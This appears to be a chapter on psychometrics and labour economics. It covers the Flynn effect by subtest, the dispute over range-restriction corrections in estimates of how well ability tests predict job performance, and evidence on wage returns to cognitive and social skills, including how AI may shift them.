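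Researchers can measure gains in test scores over time by giving the same people an old and a new edition of a test. In a study of 186 adults, the average score on Similarities, in which the examiner asks what two things have in common, was 103.0 by the norms of the 2008 Wechsler scale and 98.5 by those of the 2024 edition. The same answers score lower on the newer scale because the reference group has improved. The 4.5-point gap over 16 years is a gain of 2.8 points a decade.

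The table compares gains for American children with gains for adults, in IQ points per decade. The children's gains come from figures that Flynn, in *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, collected from successive editions of the children's scale. Trudel, Winter and Kaufman, in *Digging In*, calculated the adult gains from the latest two adult editions, except for the overall adult figure, which comes from Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*.

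| Subtest | Children, 1947–2002 | Adults, 2008–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Coding (copying symbols quickly) | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Block Design (copying patterns with blocks) | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Arithmetic | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Information (general knowledge) | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Overall IQ | 3.2 | 1.2 |

Over 55 years the children gained 24 points on Similarities and about 2 on Arithmetic. Trudel and colleagues found that Arithmetic scores fell by 2.0 points a decade among 98 American sixteen-year-olds, but the sample was so small that the true change could be zero. In Britain, children's Arithmetic scores fell by 0.4 standard deviations, or six points, between 1990 and 2003. Some of the gains on other subtests may be artefacts of changes to the tests. Kaufman (2010), cited by Trudel and colleagues, warned that publishers changed the items in Similarities and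 added teaching examples to another subtest, so the old and new versions are not quite the same test.

Flynn attributes the gain in Similarities scores to a change in how people think. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, he gives the example of a question about what dogs and rabbits have in common. A boy in 1900 would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which earns no marks. A boy in 2007 would say that both are mammals, which earns full marks, because schooling and science had made classification a habit. This habit did little for scores on Vocabulary and Information, which draw on everyday words and facts. Economists have offered another explanation for rising reasoning scores, based on the skills that employers pay for.

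Arithmetic is the odd case, since schools teach it. On national mathematics tests between 1973 and 2000, American fourth and eighth graders gained the equivalent of almost seven IQ points, but the gain had vanished by twelfth grade. Flynn's example of a Wechsler problem is "If four toys cost six dollars, how much do seven cost?" The child has to see that the problem needs a division and then a multiplication. Flynn hypothesizes that children learned to calculate earlier but got no better at working out which calculation a problem calls for.

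If the gains had been in *g*, scores should have risen most on the subtests with high *g* loadings. Similarities and Information have similar loadings, but scores rose 24 points on the first and 2 on the second. Flynn compares the subtests to the events of a decathlon. Good sprinters tend to be good high jumpers. If a generation of athletes takes up sprinting, though, their sprint times will improve but their high jumps may not, because running at the bar at full speed spoils the jump.

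More recent work supports the main point with some qualifications. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,187 twins in Louisville who took three editions of the children's scale between 1957 and 1999. Scores on the non-verbal subtests rose more than their *g* loadings would predict, and scores on the verbal subtests rose less. An analysis of five tests, *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, found that some subtests do not measure ability in the same way across generations.

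A society can therefore get much better at one skill without improving at others that correlate with it. Flynn notes that American schools have taught young children abstract pattern puzzles in the hope of improving their mathematics, because scores on the two correlate. Over the decades, puzzle scores rose sharply but Arithmetic scores hardly changed. Practice with AI tools could likewise improve a population's skill with them while its reasoning or mental arithmetic stayed the same or declined.

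The Flynn effect does not show that the tests choose the wrong people. If everyone gains 24 points on Similarities, the order of applicants stays the same, and so does the test's correlation with job performance, because a correlation doesn't depend on averages. Uneven gains cause problems for selection when an employer compares applicants with an outdated reference group, or when practice spreads unevenly, so that scores partly reflect who has practiced.

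They would also matter if they weakened the correlations among the skills. Flynn expected much the same *g* to emerge in every generation. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* fits that expectation. Among Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, an unusual group, scores rose on eleven of twelve subtests between 1992 and 2016, and the correlations among the subtests did not weaken. But in samples representative of the whole Austrian population, other researchers found that the correlations had weakened over about twenty years. If that continues, the tests' loadings on *g* will fall, and test makers will have less reason to treat one kind of content as a substitute for another.

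## Do test scores predict job performance less well than they used to?

Published estimates of how well mental tests predict job performance have fallen by more than half since 1998, from a validity coefficient of 0.51 to about 0.22. About two thirds of this fall comes from a change in how psychologists adjust the raw correlations. The rest has several possible causes that don't involve the content of the tests, so the fall alone doesn't show that the tests are out of date.

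### How a correlation of 0.28 became 0.51

The higher figure comes from a 1998 article by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which summarised 85 years of research on hiring methods and had been cited more than 6,500 times by 2023. They took the number from Hunter's earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), which compared workers' scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery with their supervisors' ratings. The average correlation in jobs of medium complexity was only 0.28 before Hunter made two corrections.

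One correction deals with the ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and this noise lowers the correlation just as error in a test does. Hunter assumed that the ratings had a reliability of 0.60. Dividing by the square root of the reliability estimates what the correlation would be with noise-free ratings:

0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36

The other correction is for range restriction. Suppose a firm tests its applicants and hires only the top half. It can later rate the work of only the people it hired, and the differences between their scores are smaller than among all the applicants, so luck, motivation and everything else that affects performance matter more by comparison. The correlation between test scores and performance will be lower among these employees than it would have been if the firm had hired everyone.

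To undo this effect, researchers need to know U, the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees. If r is the correlation among employees, the correlation among applicants is:

r(applicants) = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

When scores vary equally in the two groups, U is 1 and the formula leaves r unchanged. Hunter estimated that scores within a typical job varied 0.67 times as much as scores among applicants, which makes U about 1.5. With r at 0.36, the top of the fraction is 0.54 and the bottom is √(1 + 0.13 × 1.25) = 1.08. The result is 0.50, which matches the published 0.51 apart from rounding.

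### Where the correction went wrong

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, accept the formula but reject Hunter's value of U. Hunter had no scores for applicants, so he used the spread of scores among employees pooled from all the jobs.

About 80% of the studies tested people who were already doing the job. In the others, applicants took the test but the employers never saw the scores. So no firm in the data had used the battery to choose its staff. A firm's employees could still have more similar scores than its applicants if it had chosen them by another method that correlates with test scores, such as an interview. But Sackett and colleagues calculated that this effect is usually small. The highest correlations they found between ability tests and other selection methods were about 0.5. If a firm uses a method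 with that correlation and hires the top 30% of applicants, the standard deviation of test scores falls only to 0.90 of its original value. For it to fall to 0.67, nearly all the firms would have had to use a very similar ability test and reject almost all applicants.

A later set of 264 studies with the same battery and much the same procedure supports this argument. In those studies, the employees' standard deviation was 0.94 times the applicants', so U was 1.06. With that value, the formula raises 0.36 to 0.38 rather than 0.50.

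Other meta-analyses had a similar problem. Jesús Salgado and colleagues (2003) pooled 120 European studies but had estimates of range restriction for only 20 of them. They applied the average of those 20 to the whole set, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees. This correction and the one for noisy ratings together raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.62.

Sackett and colleagues therefore kept the correction for noisy ratings and dropped the one for range restriction, accepting that the result might be slightly too low. SIOP, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, sums up their rule as "when in doubt, don't correct". The validity of ability tests averaged 0.31 across the American battery and two European meta-analyses.

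They also lowered their estimates for methods that don't resemble schoolwork. Work-sample tests, in which candidates do part of the job, fell from 0.54 to 0.33, and unstructured interviews fell from 0.38 to 0.19. Some of these changes reflect newer data, but many come from removing the same kind of over-correction. The drop from 0.51 to 0.31 for ability tests is therefore not evidence that their content has become outdated.

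### Replies to the lower estimate

Oh, Le and Roth replied that range restriction can be substantial even among current employees. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) agree that this is possible, but only if the hiring method correlates above 0.70 with the test and the firm hires a tenth of its applicants or fewer. They find it implausible that the average study met these conditions.

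Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (2023), objects that employers select for ability even without giving a test. They ask for degrees and hold interviews, and degrees and interview ratings both correlate with general mental ability. People also tend to move into jobs that suit their ability. The people in any one occupation therefore vary less in ability than the population does, so the studies understate how well ability predicts job performance.

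Kulikowski also points out that the two figures cover different jobs: 0.51 refers to jobs of medium complexity and 0.31 to all jobs together. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) reports that Hunter's estimates rise with complexity, from 0.39 for the simplest jobs to 0.50 for the middle group and 0.56 for the most complex. But the difference in jobs explains little of the gap, since the raw correlation in the same studies was 0.28 for medium-complexity jobs and 0.25 for all jobs.

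Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend Hunter's use of the whole workforce as the comparison group, noting that the battery was a career guidance tool. A counsellor who might send a client to any kind of job needs to know how ability relates to performance across all workers.

Much of this disagreement is about which population the correlation should describe. An employer choosing among applicants needs the correlation among applicants. If degree requirements have already kept many people from applying, the test is less useful to that employer, and the estimate shouldn't be corrected upward to make up for the lost validity. Someone who wants to know how strongly ability affects performance in general needs the correlation in the whole population, which will be higher. Kulikowski's argument about degrees and job choice is a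 good one for estimating that higher correlation, but it doesn't justify using 0.51 as a guide for employers.

Researchers still disagree about how much to correct the raw correlations. According to Salgado and Moscoso, Schmidt and other colleagues revised Hunter's figures upwards in 2008 using a new formula for indirect range restriction, which raised the estimate for medium-complexity jobs to 0.62. The same raw correlations have therefore produced estimates from 0.36 to 0.62. *Validity of constructed-response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a review of tests for admitting students to health courses, left its 100 correlations uncorrected and said the right size of adjustment was actively debated, with one side favouring 0% to 30% and the other 30% to more than 70%. Several of the critics have since co-written *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski,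 Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

### Studies from this century

The estimates discussed so far rest mainly on twentieth-century data. Sackett and other colleagues pooled only studies from this century in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, published online in December 2023. Across 153 samples and 40,740 people, the average raw correlation was 0.16. It rose to 0.22 after they corrected every study for noisy ratings and corrected for range restriction only in studies that had tested applicants.

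This method is slightly more generous than the one behind 0.31, so stricter corrections can't explain the drop to 0.22. The raw correlations for the American battery had already started to fall, from 0.25 in the earlier studies to 0.21 in the later ones. The comparison across the century is rough because the studies used different tests in different jobs, but the estimates all point to a decline.

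A still larger synthesis appeared in the *Journal of Business and Psychology* in 2026. According to Dolan (2026), *Intelligence tests are a weaker predictor of job performance than long believed*, it covers more than 109,000 workers in over 200 recent samples and puts the validity of ability tests at less than half the old benchmark, or below about 0.26. It probably includes many of the 153 earlier samples, so it adds more precision than independent confirmation.

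The last column of the table shows how many above-average performers an employer would get, under each estimate, by hiring 1,000 people with above-average scores. Hiring 1,000 people at random would yield about 500.

| Estimate | Studies | Raw correlation | Corrected correlation | Above-average performers per 1,000 hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | American battery, medium-complexity jobs | 0.28 | 0.51 | 670 |
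| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | American battery and two European meta-analyses | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.31 | 600 |
| *A Contemporary Look*, 2023 | 153 samples from this century | 0.16 | 0.22 | 570 |

These are averages, and validity varies a good deal between workplaces. In this century's studies, the corrected values have a standard deviation of 0.11 after allowing for chance, so validity should be between 0.08 and 0.36 in about four workplaces out of five. Some employers would get almost nothing from an ability test, while others would get better predictions than the twentieth-century average.

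The lower figures also reduce how much an ability test adds to other methods. Sackett and colleagues compared a combination of six selection methods with and without an ability test. Leaving the test out cut the combination's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones. Whether employers should drop the tests is a separate dispute, which also involves cost and fairness. All these figures are for job performance. For long and expensive training, Sackett and colleagues still considered ability the best available predictor in 2023, although nobody had yet rechecked that evidence for over-correction.

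### A better educated applicant pool

If scores predict performance less well than they used to, one reason may be that applicants have become more alike, as Steel and Fariborzi (2024) suggest in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*. They first compared applicants' scores on the Wonderlic, a short general ability test that many employers use, across four periods. Within each occupation, the scores had become less spread out over time, which they attribute to rising education.

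Across the 21 occupations compared in all four periods, the average standard deviation of applicants' ability scores fell from 7.5 points in 1973 to 5.8 in 2014. For cashiers it fell from 7.4 to 5.7, and for truck drivers from 7.7 to 5.7. The spread of ability in the national population is very stable, so the change is in who applies for which job.

Steel and Fariborzi analysed 649 correlations between ability scores and performance, from the General Aptitude Test Battery and the Wonderlic. At the extremes, ability explained 42.3% of the differences in performance in the historical data and 2.6% in the contemporary data, a sixteenfold drop. The correlation itself fell about fourfold, from 0.65 to 0.16. The comparison also depends on a large correction for range restriction in the older data, of the kind that Sackett and colleagues reject. The correction is now minimal in about 75% of cases.

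Steel and Fariborzi's explanation is that employers use degrees as a substitute for a test. People with low scores are less likely to have a degree, so fewer of them apply, while people with high scores go on to jobs that ask for more education. The remaining applicants are similar in ability, so a test finds only small differences between them. Steel and Fariborzi call this "an incredibly inefficient form" of assessing ability, since people spend years in education to show what a short test could measure.

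The range restriction formula gives a rough idea of how much this filter could explain. If the standard deviation among applicants falls from 7.5 to 5.8, U is 0.77. Starting from the raw correlation of 0.25 in the older American studies:

0.77 × 0.25 / √(1 + 0.25² × (0.77² − 1)) = 0.20

So even if the test, the jobs and the effect of ability on performance stayed the same, the correlation would drop from 0.25 to about 0.20 because the applicants had become more alike. The average in this century's studies is 0.16, so the education filter would account for a little over half of the fall. This is only a rough estimate, because the calculation mixes data from different tests and assumes that the spread of scores narrowed as much among employees as among applicants.

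This also means the fall might be reversible. If employers stopped asking for degrees, a wider range of people would apply, and the same test would predict performance better.

### What employers count as good performance

Changes in how job performance is judged could explain some of the remaining fall. Researchers working with Sackett suggested that manufacturing jobs, which dominated the older data, were once judged mainly on the quantity and quality of output. Much work now happens in teams, and supervisors may give credit for cooperation and helpfulness, which have less to do with mental ability. An ability test would then predict the overall rating less well, even if it predicted technical performance as well as before.

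Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly. Ability predicts performance better in complex jobs than in simple ones, so a move from factory work to more complex work should have raised the average correlation. Broader ratings would explain a decline only if they lowered the correlation by more than that.

Performance ratings could also have become noisier. Ozkum's *Do selection tests "really" work better than we think they do?* (2024) cites an analysis that attributes only 30% of the variation in ratings to the person rated. Another 30% comes from differences between raters, such as how strict they are, 12% from how particular raters see particular workers, and 28% from other sources.

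Foster and colleagues (2024) concluded from similar figures that selection tests work much better than they seem to. Eight common methods together explain 16.4% of the variation in performance ratings. If only a quarter of the variation in ratings is due to the worker, the methods explain about 66% of what they could explain. Ozkum objects that this holds only if the methods are unrelated to all the other sources of variation, such as a rater's liking for a particular worker. In a simulation with 1,000 artificial workers, the eight methods explained only 9.8% of the variation due to the worker. That result depends on how Ozkum built the artificial data, so it mainly shows that the 66% estimate is unreliable.

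Noise in ratings lowers the correlation in every period, so it can explain a fall only if ratings have become noisier. There is some reason to think they have. Sackett and colleagues cite research that puts the reliability of ratings at 0.61 for non-managerial jobs and 0.46 for managerial ones. If a whole workforce moved from non-managerial to managerial jobs, a raw correlation of 0.25 would fall to 0.22, and the real shift has been much smaller.

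Output records don't depend on raters' opinions. Salgado and Moscoso report that, in jobs without piece rates, the reliability of measured output rises from 0.55 over one week to 0.97 over thirty weeks. Most office jobs, though, produce nothing that an employer can count so easily. Wages are another possible criterion, but they have problems too.

### Could outdated content explain some of the fall?

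The timing makes AI an unlikely cause. The correlations for the American battery dropped from 0.25 to 0.21 within a research programme that ended before most office workers had a computer. Nearly all of this century's studies in the 2023 meta-analysis were done before employees had AI assistants. Spreadsheets and accounting software could have made some test content less relevant over that period, but we can't tell from the average correlation, because a filtered applicant pool and a broader view of performance would also lower it.

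One way to separate the explanations is to look at the slope instead of the correlation. The slope is the number of points by which the average rating rises for each extra point on the test. The two are related as follows:

correlation = slope × (standard deviation of scores / standard deviation of ratings)

When applicants become more alike, the standard deviation of scores falls and so does the correlation, but the slope stays the same. Ten extra points on the test still go with the same improvement in performance, but fewer people are ten points apart. If the tested skill has become less useful at work, the slope falls too. In the rough calculation above, the filter brought the correlation down to 0.20 with no change in the slope. To bring it down to 0.16, the slope would have to fall by about a fifth, if ratings kept the same spread. On these figures, outdated content could explain at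 most that fall in the slope, and broader ratings account for part of it.

A lower slope would not be conclusive, because broader ratings could also cause one. Distinguishing the two explanations requires separate results for each subtest, type of job and period.

| | More similar applicants | Broader ratings | Outdated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | Stays the same | Falls | Falls |
| Subtests that lose validity | All | All | Those that resemble work machines now do |
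| Jobs most affected | Those where education requirements rose | Those where teamwork became more important | Those where machines took over the tested task |

For the bookkeepers in the earlier example, a researcher would compare how well an arithmetic subtest and a vocabulary subtest predicted performance before and after accounting software arrived. Suppose the validity of arithmetic fell from 0.25 to 0.10 and that of vocabulary from 0.20 to 0.15, so that arithmetic lost 0.10 more. The researcher would then make the same comparison in a job where calculation never mattered much, such as truck driving. If the two subtests lost the same amount of validity there, the extra 0.10 among bookkeepers would be good evidence that software had made the arithmetic subtest less useful. A filter on education would be unlikely to produce that pattern unless it narrowed the range of arithmetic scores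 much more than that of vocabulary scores, and only among bookkeepers.

Researchers have done parts of this analysis, but apparently nobody has combined them. Nye and colleagues separated the narrow abilities, but pooled studies from 1990 onwards. Steel and Fariborzi separated occupations and periods, but used overall ability scores. Salgado and Moscoso reanalysed 630 samples from the General Aptitude Test Battery by job complexity and type of criterion, again using overall scores.

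The full analysis is difficult with the available data. The General Aptitude Test Battery has separate tests of computation, arithmetic reasoning and vocabulary, and the US Employment Service compared its scores with job performance in hundreds of occupations, using a standard rating form. But those studies end around the time computers began to spread through offices. The Wonderlic covers the later period, but its users normally get a single total score rather than a score for each skill.

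The US military may be the best place to study whether test scores have become worse at predicting job performance. It has given recruits the same kinds of subtest for decades, and in the 1980s it measured soldiers' performance with hands-on tasks, such as repairing a broken radio while a trained observer filled in a checklist. Researchers could repeat those measurements in jobs that software has since changed and in jobs that it has not, to see whether particular subtests now predict performance less well.

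## Has the labour market changed which skills it pays for?

Researchers can also judge a test by how well it predicts wages. Unlike supervisors' ratings, wages don't depend on one manager's opinion, and researchers can compare them across a whole generation, including people a particular employer would have turned away. If a tested ability has become less useful at work, employers should eventually pay less for it.

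In the United States, the extra pay associated with high test scores was smaller in the 2000s than in the 1980s, while the extra pay for social skill grew. The decline was no larger for mathematics scores than for verbal scores. One reanalysis attributes the decline among white men to a change in the spread of scores rather than in the skills employers pay for.

### The task model

Economists often explain changes in the pay for skills with the task model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks. In the version that David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published in 2003, computers take over tasks that follow explicit rules, such as adding up a column of figures. People keep the tasks whose rules nobody can write down, such as working out what a client is worried about, because computers are much worse at them. With the routine work gone, people spend more time on these tasks. Deming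 (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, concludes that automation usually raises the value of the skills it cannot replace.

Suppose a set of accounts takes a bookkeeper six hours of calculation and two hours of checking. Someone who calculates 10% faster than average finishes about 7% more accounts, while someone who checks 10% faster finishes only about 2% more. If the firm then buys software that does the calculation, calculating faster no longer helps, and the person who checks 10% faster finishes 10% more accounts. The value of a skill is roughly proportional to the share of working time spent using it, so the task model is a theory of why the weights in the earlier model of job performance change.

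The example leaves out prices. Each bookkeeper can now finish four times as many accounts, and unless clients want that many, fees will fall and firms will need fewer bookkeepers. Firms might then keep the bookkeepers who are best at checking without paying them more for that skill.

### Test scores and pay in two American generations

The main evidence on what employers pay for ability comes from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, in which the US government tests a representative sample of young people and follows their education and pay. Castex and Dechter (2014), in *The Changing Roles of Education and Ability in Wage Determination*, compared about 9,900 people who took the test in 1980 with about 5,900 who took it in the late 1990s. Both groups took the Armed Forces Qualification Test, half of which consists of arithmetic (word problems and simple sums) and half of vocabulary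 and reading. The researchers then looked at hourly wages between the ages of 18 and 28, which meant 1980 to 1991 for the first group and 1999 to 2008 for the second. For each group they fitted an equation of this form:

ln(wage) = b₁ × education + b₂ × test score + b₃ × experience + other factors

The logarithm lets us read the coefficients as approximate percentages. If b₂ is 0.096, a person who scores one standard deviation higher than someone with the same education and experience earns about 9.6% more. Economists call this the return to the score. The table gives the returns for the whole test and for separate mathematics and verbal scores.

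| | Men, 1980s | Men, 2000s | Women, 1980s | Women, 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 9.6% | 3.3% | 10.8% | 6.2% |
| Mathematics | 11.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% | 6.5% |
| Verbal | 6.7% | 1.9% | 8.2% | 5.1% |

Verbal scores lost at least as much of their return as mathematics scores, which we would not expect if computers had made only the arithmetic in the test out of date. Among men, the return fell by 72% for verbal scores and 59% for mathematics. Among women, it fell by 39% and 38% respectively. But the mathematics score also includes a test of mathematical knowledge, so the return to simple sums could have fallen more steeply than these figures show.

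Castex and Dechter ruled out several other explanations. The return fell by a similar proportion when they compared people in the same occupations and industries. It also fell among people who seem to have tried hard on the test. The second survey paid participants less in real terms, and some said they took the test for the money or because they had nothing else to do. Among men who gave better reasons, such as wanting to see how well they could do, the return was 4.6%, still less than half of the 9.6% in the 1980s.

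The return to education, by contrast, rose. With test scores held constant, the premium for a man with a bachelor's degree over one who had not finished high school was 43% larger in the 2000s. This fits Steel and Fariborzi's suggestion that employers had come to rely on degrees instead of judging ability directly. But the degree had not become a much closer substitute for the test, because the correlation between men's scores and their years of schooling hardly changed (0.56 in the first group and 0.53 in the second).

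Castex and Dechter attribute the fall in the value of ability to slower technological change. In both periods, men with high scores earned only slightly more when they started work. In the 1980s their advantage grew with experience, but in the 2000s it did not. The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps had proposed in 1966 that ability pays most when workers have to adapt to new technology. By a measure based on the falling price of equipment and software, technology improved by 5% to 7% a year in the 1980s and 1990s but by only 1% a year in the 2000s. On this account, ability lost value because work had become more stable, not because computers had taken over mental tasks. If so, a new burst of change from AI should make ability more valuable again.

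Older evidence, from when computers were spreading through offices, fits this account. Castex and Dechter cite an estimate that a rising return to mathematics scores accounted for 38% of the growth in the pay premium for education among 24-year-old American men between 1978 and 1986.

### The rising price of social skill

Deming argues that computers had spread from clerical work to the tasks of highly skilled people, such as preparing taxes and searching legal documents, and that the work left to people increasingly involved teamwork. In his model, workers on a team trade tasks so that each does what they are best at, and social skill makes these trades easier. So a good analyst who is hard to work with ends up doing tasks that a colleague could have done better.

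Deming used the same two surveys but studied 14,998 people between the ages of 25 and 33. Among full-time workers, the return to a standard deviation of test score fell from 20.3% in the first survey to 15.1% in the second, while the return to social skill rose from 2.0% to 3.7%. These returns to test scores are higher than Castex and Dechter's partly because they don't hold education constant. With education held constant, Deming's estimate fell from 12.9% to 6.8%. Social skill also became a better predictor of having a full-time job. An extra standard deviation was associated with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance in the first survey and a 3.0 point higher chance in the second.

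The weak point is the measure of social skill, which was based on two self-ratings of sociability for the first group and two items from a personality questionnaire for the second. Some of the increase could come from better questions. But data on occupations, which don't depend on those answers, show the same trend. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that demand a lot of social skill grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of the workforce. Jobs that need a lot of mathematics but little social skill, including many in engineering and science, shrank by 3.3 points.

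Sweden has a more consistent measure from its military draft, which assessed nearly every Swedish man at 18 or 19 until the 2000s. The men took tests of reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical understanding, and a psychologist interviewed each of them for 25 minutes to rate qualities such as perseverance, emotional stability and ability to function in a group. *The rising return to non-cognitive skill* (Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2018) matched these scores with wages at ages 38 to 42 for men born between 1951 and 1975. In the private sector, the wage return to a one-standard-deviation higher interview rating doubled from about 7% in 1992 to 14% in 2013. The return to the cognitive score rose a little in the late 1990s and then fell after 2000. The gap between the two returns widened more in industries and occupations that invested heavily in information technology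 or moved work abroad, as the task model predicts.

Ability tests still look useful in both studies. Even in the later American group, a standard deviation of test score was worth four times as much as one of social skill. In Sweden, the two draft scores together accounted for more of the variation in wages than seven levels of education did. These results are a reason to keep ability tests and add a measure of social skill.

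### Pay as a cause of rising scores

Pay may also influence which skills people choose to develop. Hermo, Päällysaho and colleagues (2022), in *Labor Market Returns and the Evolution of Cognitive Skills*, used this idea to explain part of the Flynn effect. They linked the draft scores of Swedish men born between 1962 and 1975 to their earnings in tax records. The men had all taken the same two tests, one that asked them to draw conclusions from statements full of negations and conditions, and one that asked them to pick synonyms.

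| | Change in average score (percentile points) | Extra pay per percentile point, born 1962 | Extra pay per percentile point, born 1975 | Change in score if pay had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +4.4 | 0.48% | 0.40% | +2.8 |
| Vocabulary | −2.9 | 0.16% | 0.09% | +3.0 |

Reasoning scores rose even though the pay for reasoning fell by about 17%, but the pay for vocabulary fell further, by about 44%. Hermo and colleagues assume that parents, children and schools have limited time and effort, and shift them towards the skill that pays relatively better. They estimated how easily effort moves between the two skills, then calculated how scores would have changed if the pay for each had stayed at its 1962 level (last column). Reasoning scores would have risen by 2.8 points instead of 4.4, so changes in pay account for 37% of the rise. Vocabulary scores would have risen instead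 of falling, so changes in pay account for all of the fall.

Hermo and colleagues' estimate of 37% depends on their assumption that improvements in conditions other than pay, such as health and schooling, helped reasoning and vocabulary in equal proportion. This is hard to test. Some evidence suggests that better nutrition helps reasoning more, which would make the estimate too high, and that longer schooling helps vocabulary more, which would make it too low. Other evidence suggests that families and schools did change their priorities. In a survey of 716 Swedish parents, those with younger children were more likely to put critical thinking ahead of remembering facts, and primary school curricula shifted the same way.

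In both the Swedish data and the American data on men, the wage return to verbal knowledge fell by a larger proportion than the return to reasoning or mathematics. Hermo and colleagues do not explain why employers came to pay less for vocabulary. Judged by wages up to the 2010s, the vocabulary subtest looks more out of date than mental arithmetic, which critics of the old tests usually single out.

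### Evidence that ability still pays

Hellerstein, Luo and Urzúa (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Cohorts*, question whether the pay gain from higher test scores fell at all for white men in the United States. That gain is estimated as the slope of a regression line, which is a weighted average of the slopes at different points along the scale, with weights that depend on how the scores are spread. In an invented example, an extra point raises pay by 0.2% among low scorers and 0.8% among everyone else. If low scorers get 20% of the weight, the average slope is 0.68%. If they get 55%, it falls to 0.47%, even though an extra point still raises pay by the same amount within each group.

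The later survey group also included more white men with very low scores. Hellerstein and colleagues found that the return per point for white men fell from 0.68% to 0.46% between the two groups, but it did not change when they gave both groups the earlier spread of scores. For white women, the same adjustment made the fall larger, though it was still much smaller than the unadjusted fall for white men.

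This result would be less convincing if the low scores came from a fault in the newer, computerised test, which has oddly large margins of error for low scorers. Hellerstein and colleagues reply that two other national surveys show the same widening of scores, and that a faulty test should have distorted women's results in the same way. Their main analysis covers only white Americans, so it does not address the fall that Castex and Dechter found among black workers. They also cite Catherine Weinberger (2014), who compared Americans in their last year of high school in 1972 with those in 1992. Seven years after graduation, the return to mathematics scores was higher in the later group.

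Returns to numeracy also look high in the adult skills survey run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the first round, in 2011–12, prime-age workers earned 18% more for each additional standard deviation of numeracy, on average across 22 countries. The American figures may be too low, because most of them stop before the age of 34, and studies of people early in their careers underestimate the lifetime return to skills by about a quarter. In the second round, in 2023, numeracy and education were again linked to higher wages, but their links with employment were weaker than ten years earlier. The OECD suggests that this is because employers were short of staff in 2023 and hired people they would otherwise have passed over.

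### Has generative AI changed the pay for ability?

There are good arguments both that AI will narrow the pay gap between people of high and low ability and that it will widen it. The argument for narrowing is deBoer's, restated in terms of the task model. Once AI supplies the reasoning, the return to reasoning should fall, as the return to calculation did in the bookkeeping example. Experiments in which an AI assistant helps the weaker workers most also support this view.

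The economist Eric Hanushek (2026) predicts the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that the American economy rewards skills because skilled people adapt better to change, and that AI will bring a great deal of change. Like Loury, he expects AI to complement high skills. He also expects it to replace low ones, so pay would rise at the top and fall at the bottom. He offers no data on wages since AI arrived, but his argument is close to Castex and Dechter's, which is based on data. If they are right about why returns fell, faster technological change could push the return for young men back towards the 9.6% of the 1980s.

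The two predictions are about different stages of the same process. While firms are reorganising around AI, people who learn quickly should have an advantage. If AI later takes over the tasks they learned, that advantage should shrink. So a rise in the return to ability over the next few years would not show that the increase will last.

The early evidence is thin, and most of it concerns education. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that the extra pay associated with exposure to generative AI shrinks as workers' education rises, which supports the narrowing prediction in one city. But pay was also lower where competition for jobs was intense, so AI replacing skills does not fully explain the pattern. Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz, writing for the OECD, report that returns to formal education have been declining and attribute this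 to broad changes in the labour market rather than to AI alone.

American pay data are hard to interpret for two reasons. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of pay for schooling and experience, reports that the education premium had already stopped rising before 2022, so a flat or falling premium afterwards does not by itself show an effect of AI. In addition, the US Census Bureau changed the method it uses to hide the exact pay of very high earners in April 2023. The change raised their recorded pay, which can inflate the measured premium in the occupations most exposed to AI just after chatbots came into wide use.

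Even an accurate estimate of the education premium would be a poor guide to the return to ability test scores. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, the return to education rose in the United States while the estimated return to test scores fell.

Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, studied what jobs require rather than what they pay. They matched 383 AI benchmarks with the abilities, skills and kinds of knowledge that the O*NET database lists for American occupations, and tracked the requirements from 2011 to 2025. Within an occupation, the required proficiency tended to rise in the capabilities where AI had improved most. But the occupations most exposed to AI came to require a narrower range of capabilities. These are correlations, and many of the changes came before generative AI. If the pattern continues, more of a broad test battery will be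 irrelevant to a given job, and the relevant parts will matter more.

A direct test would compare how much the same ability score raised pay before and after AI arrived, in occupations that use AI heavily and in those that do not. Researchers could start with the younger of the two American cohorts, whose members are now in their forties and have teenage scores on record. They could check, for example, whether the pay advantage from a higher mathematics score fell more for accountants than for nurses after 2022. A cleaner comparison between generations will take longer. The US government plans a new cohort of the survey, but its members will not reach their late twenties until well into the 2030s.

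### Wages when AI does nearly everything

Wages work as a criterion only while differences between workers affect output. In the bookkeeping example, suppose AI takes over most of the checking as well, leaving only conversations with clients. Those conversations now fill the working day, so skill at them has the full weight that calculation and checking used to share. If AI takes over the conversations too, a good bookkeeper and a poor one produce the same accounts, and the return to every skill falls to zero.

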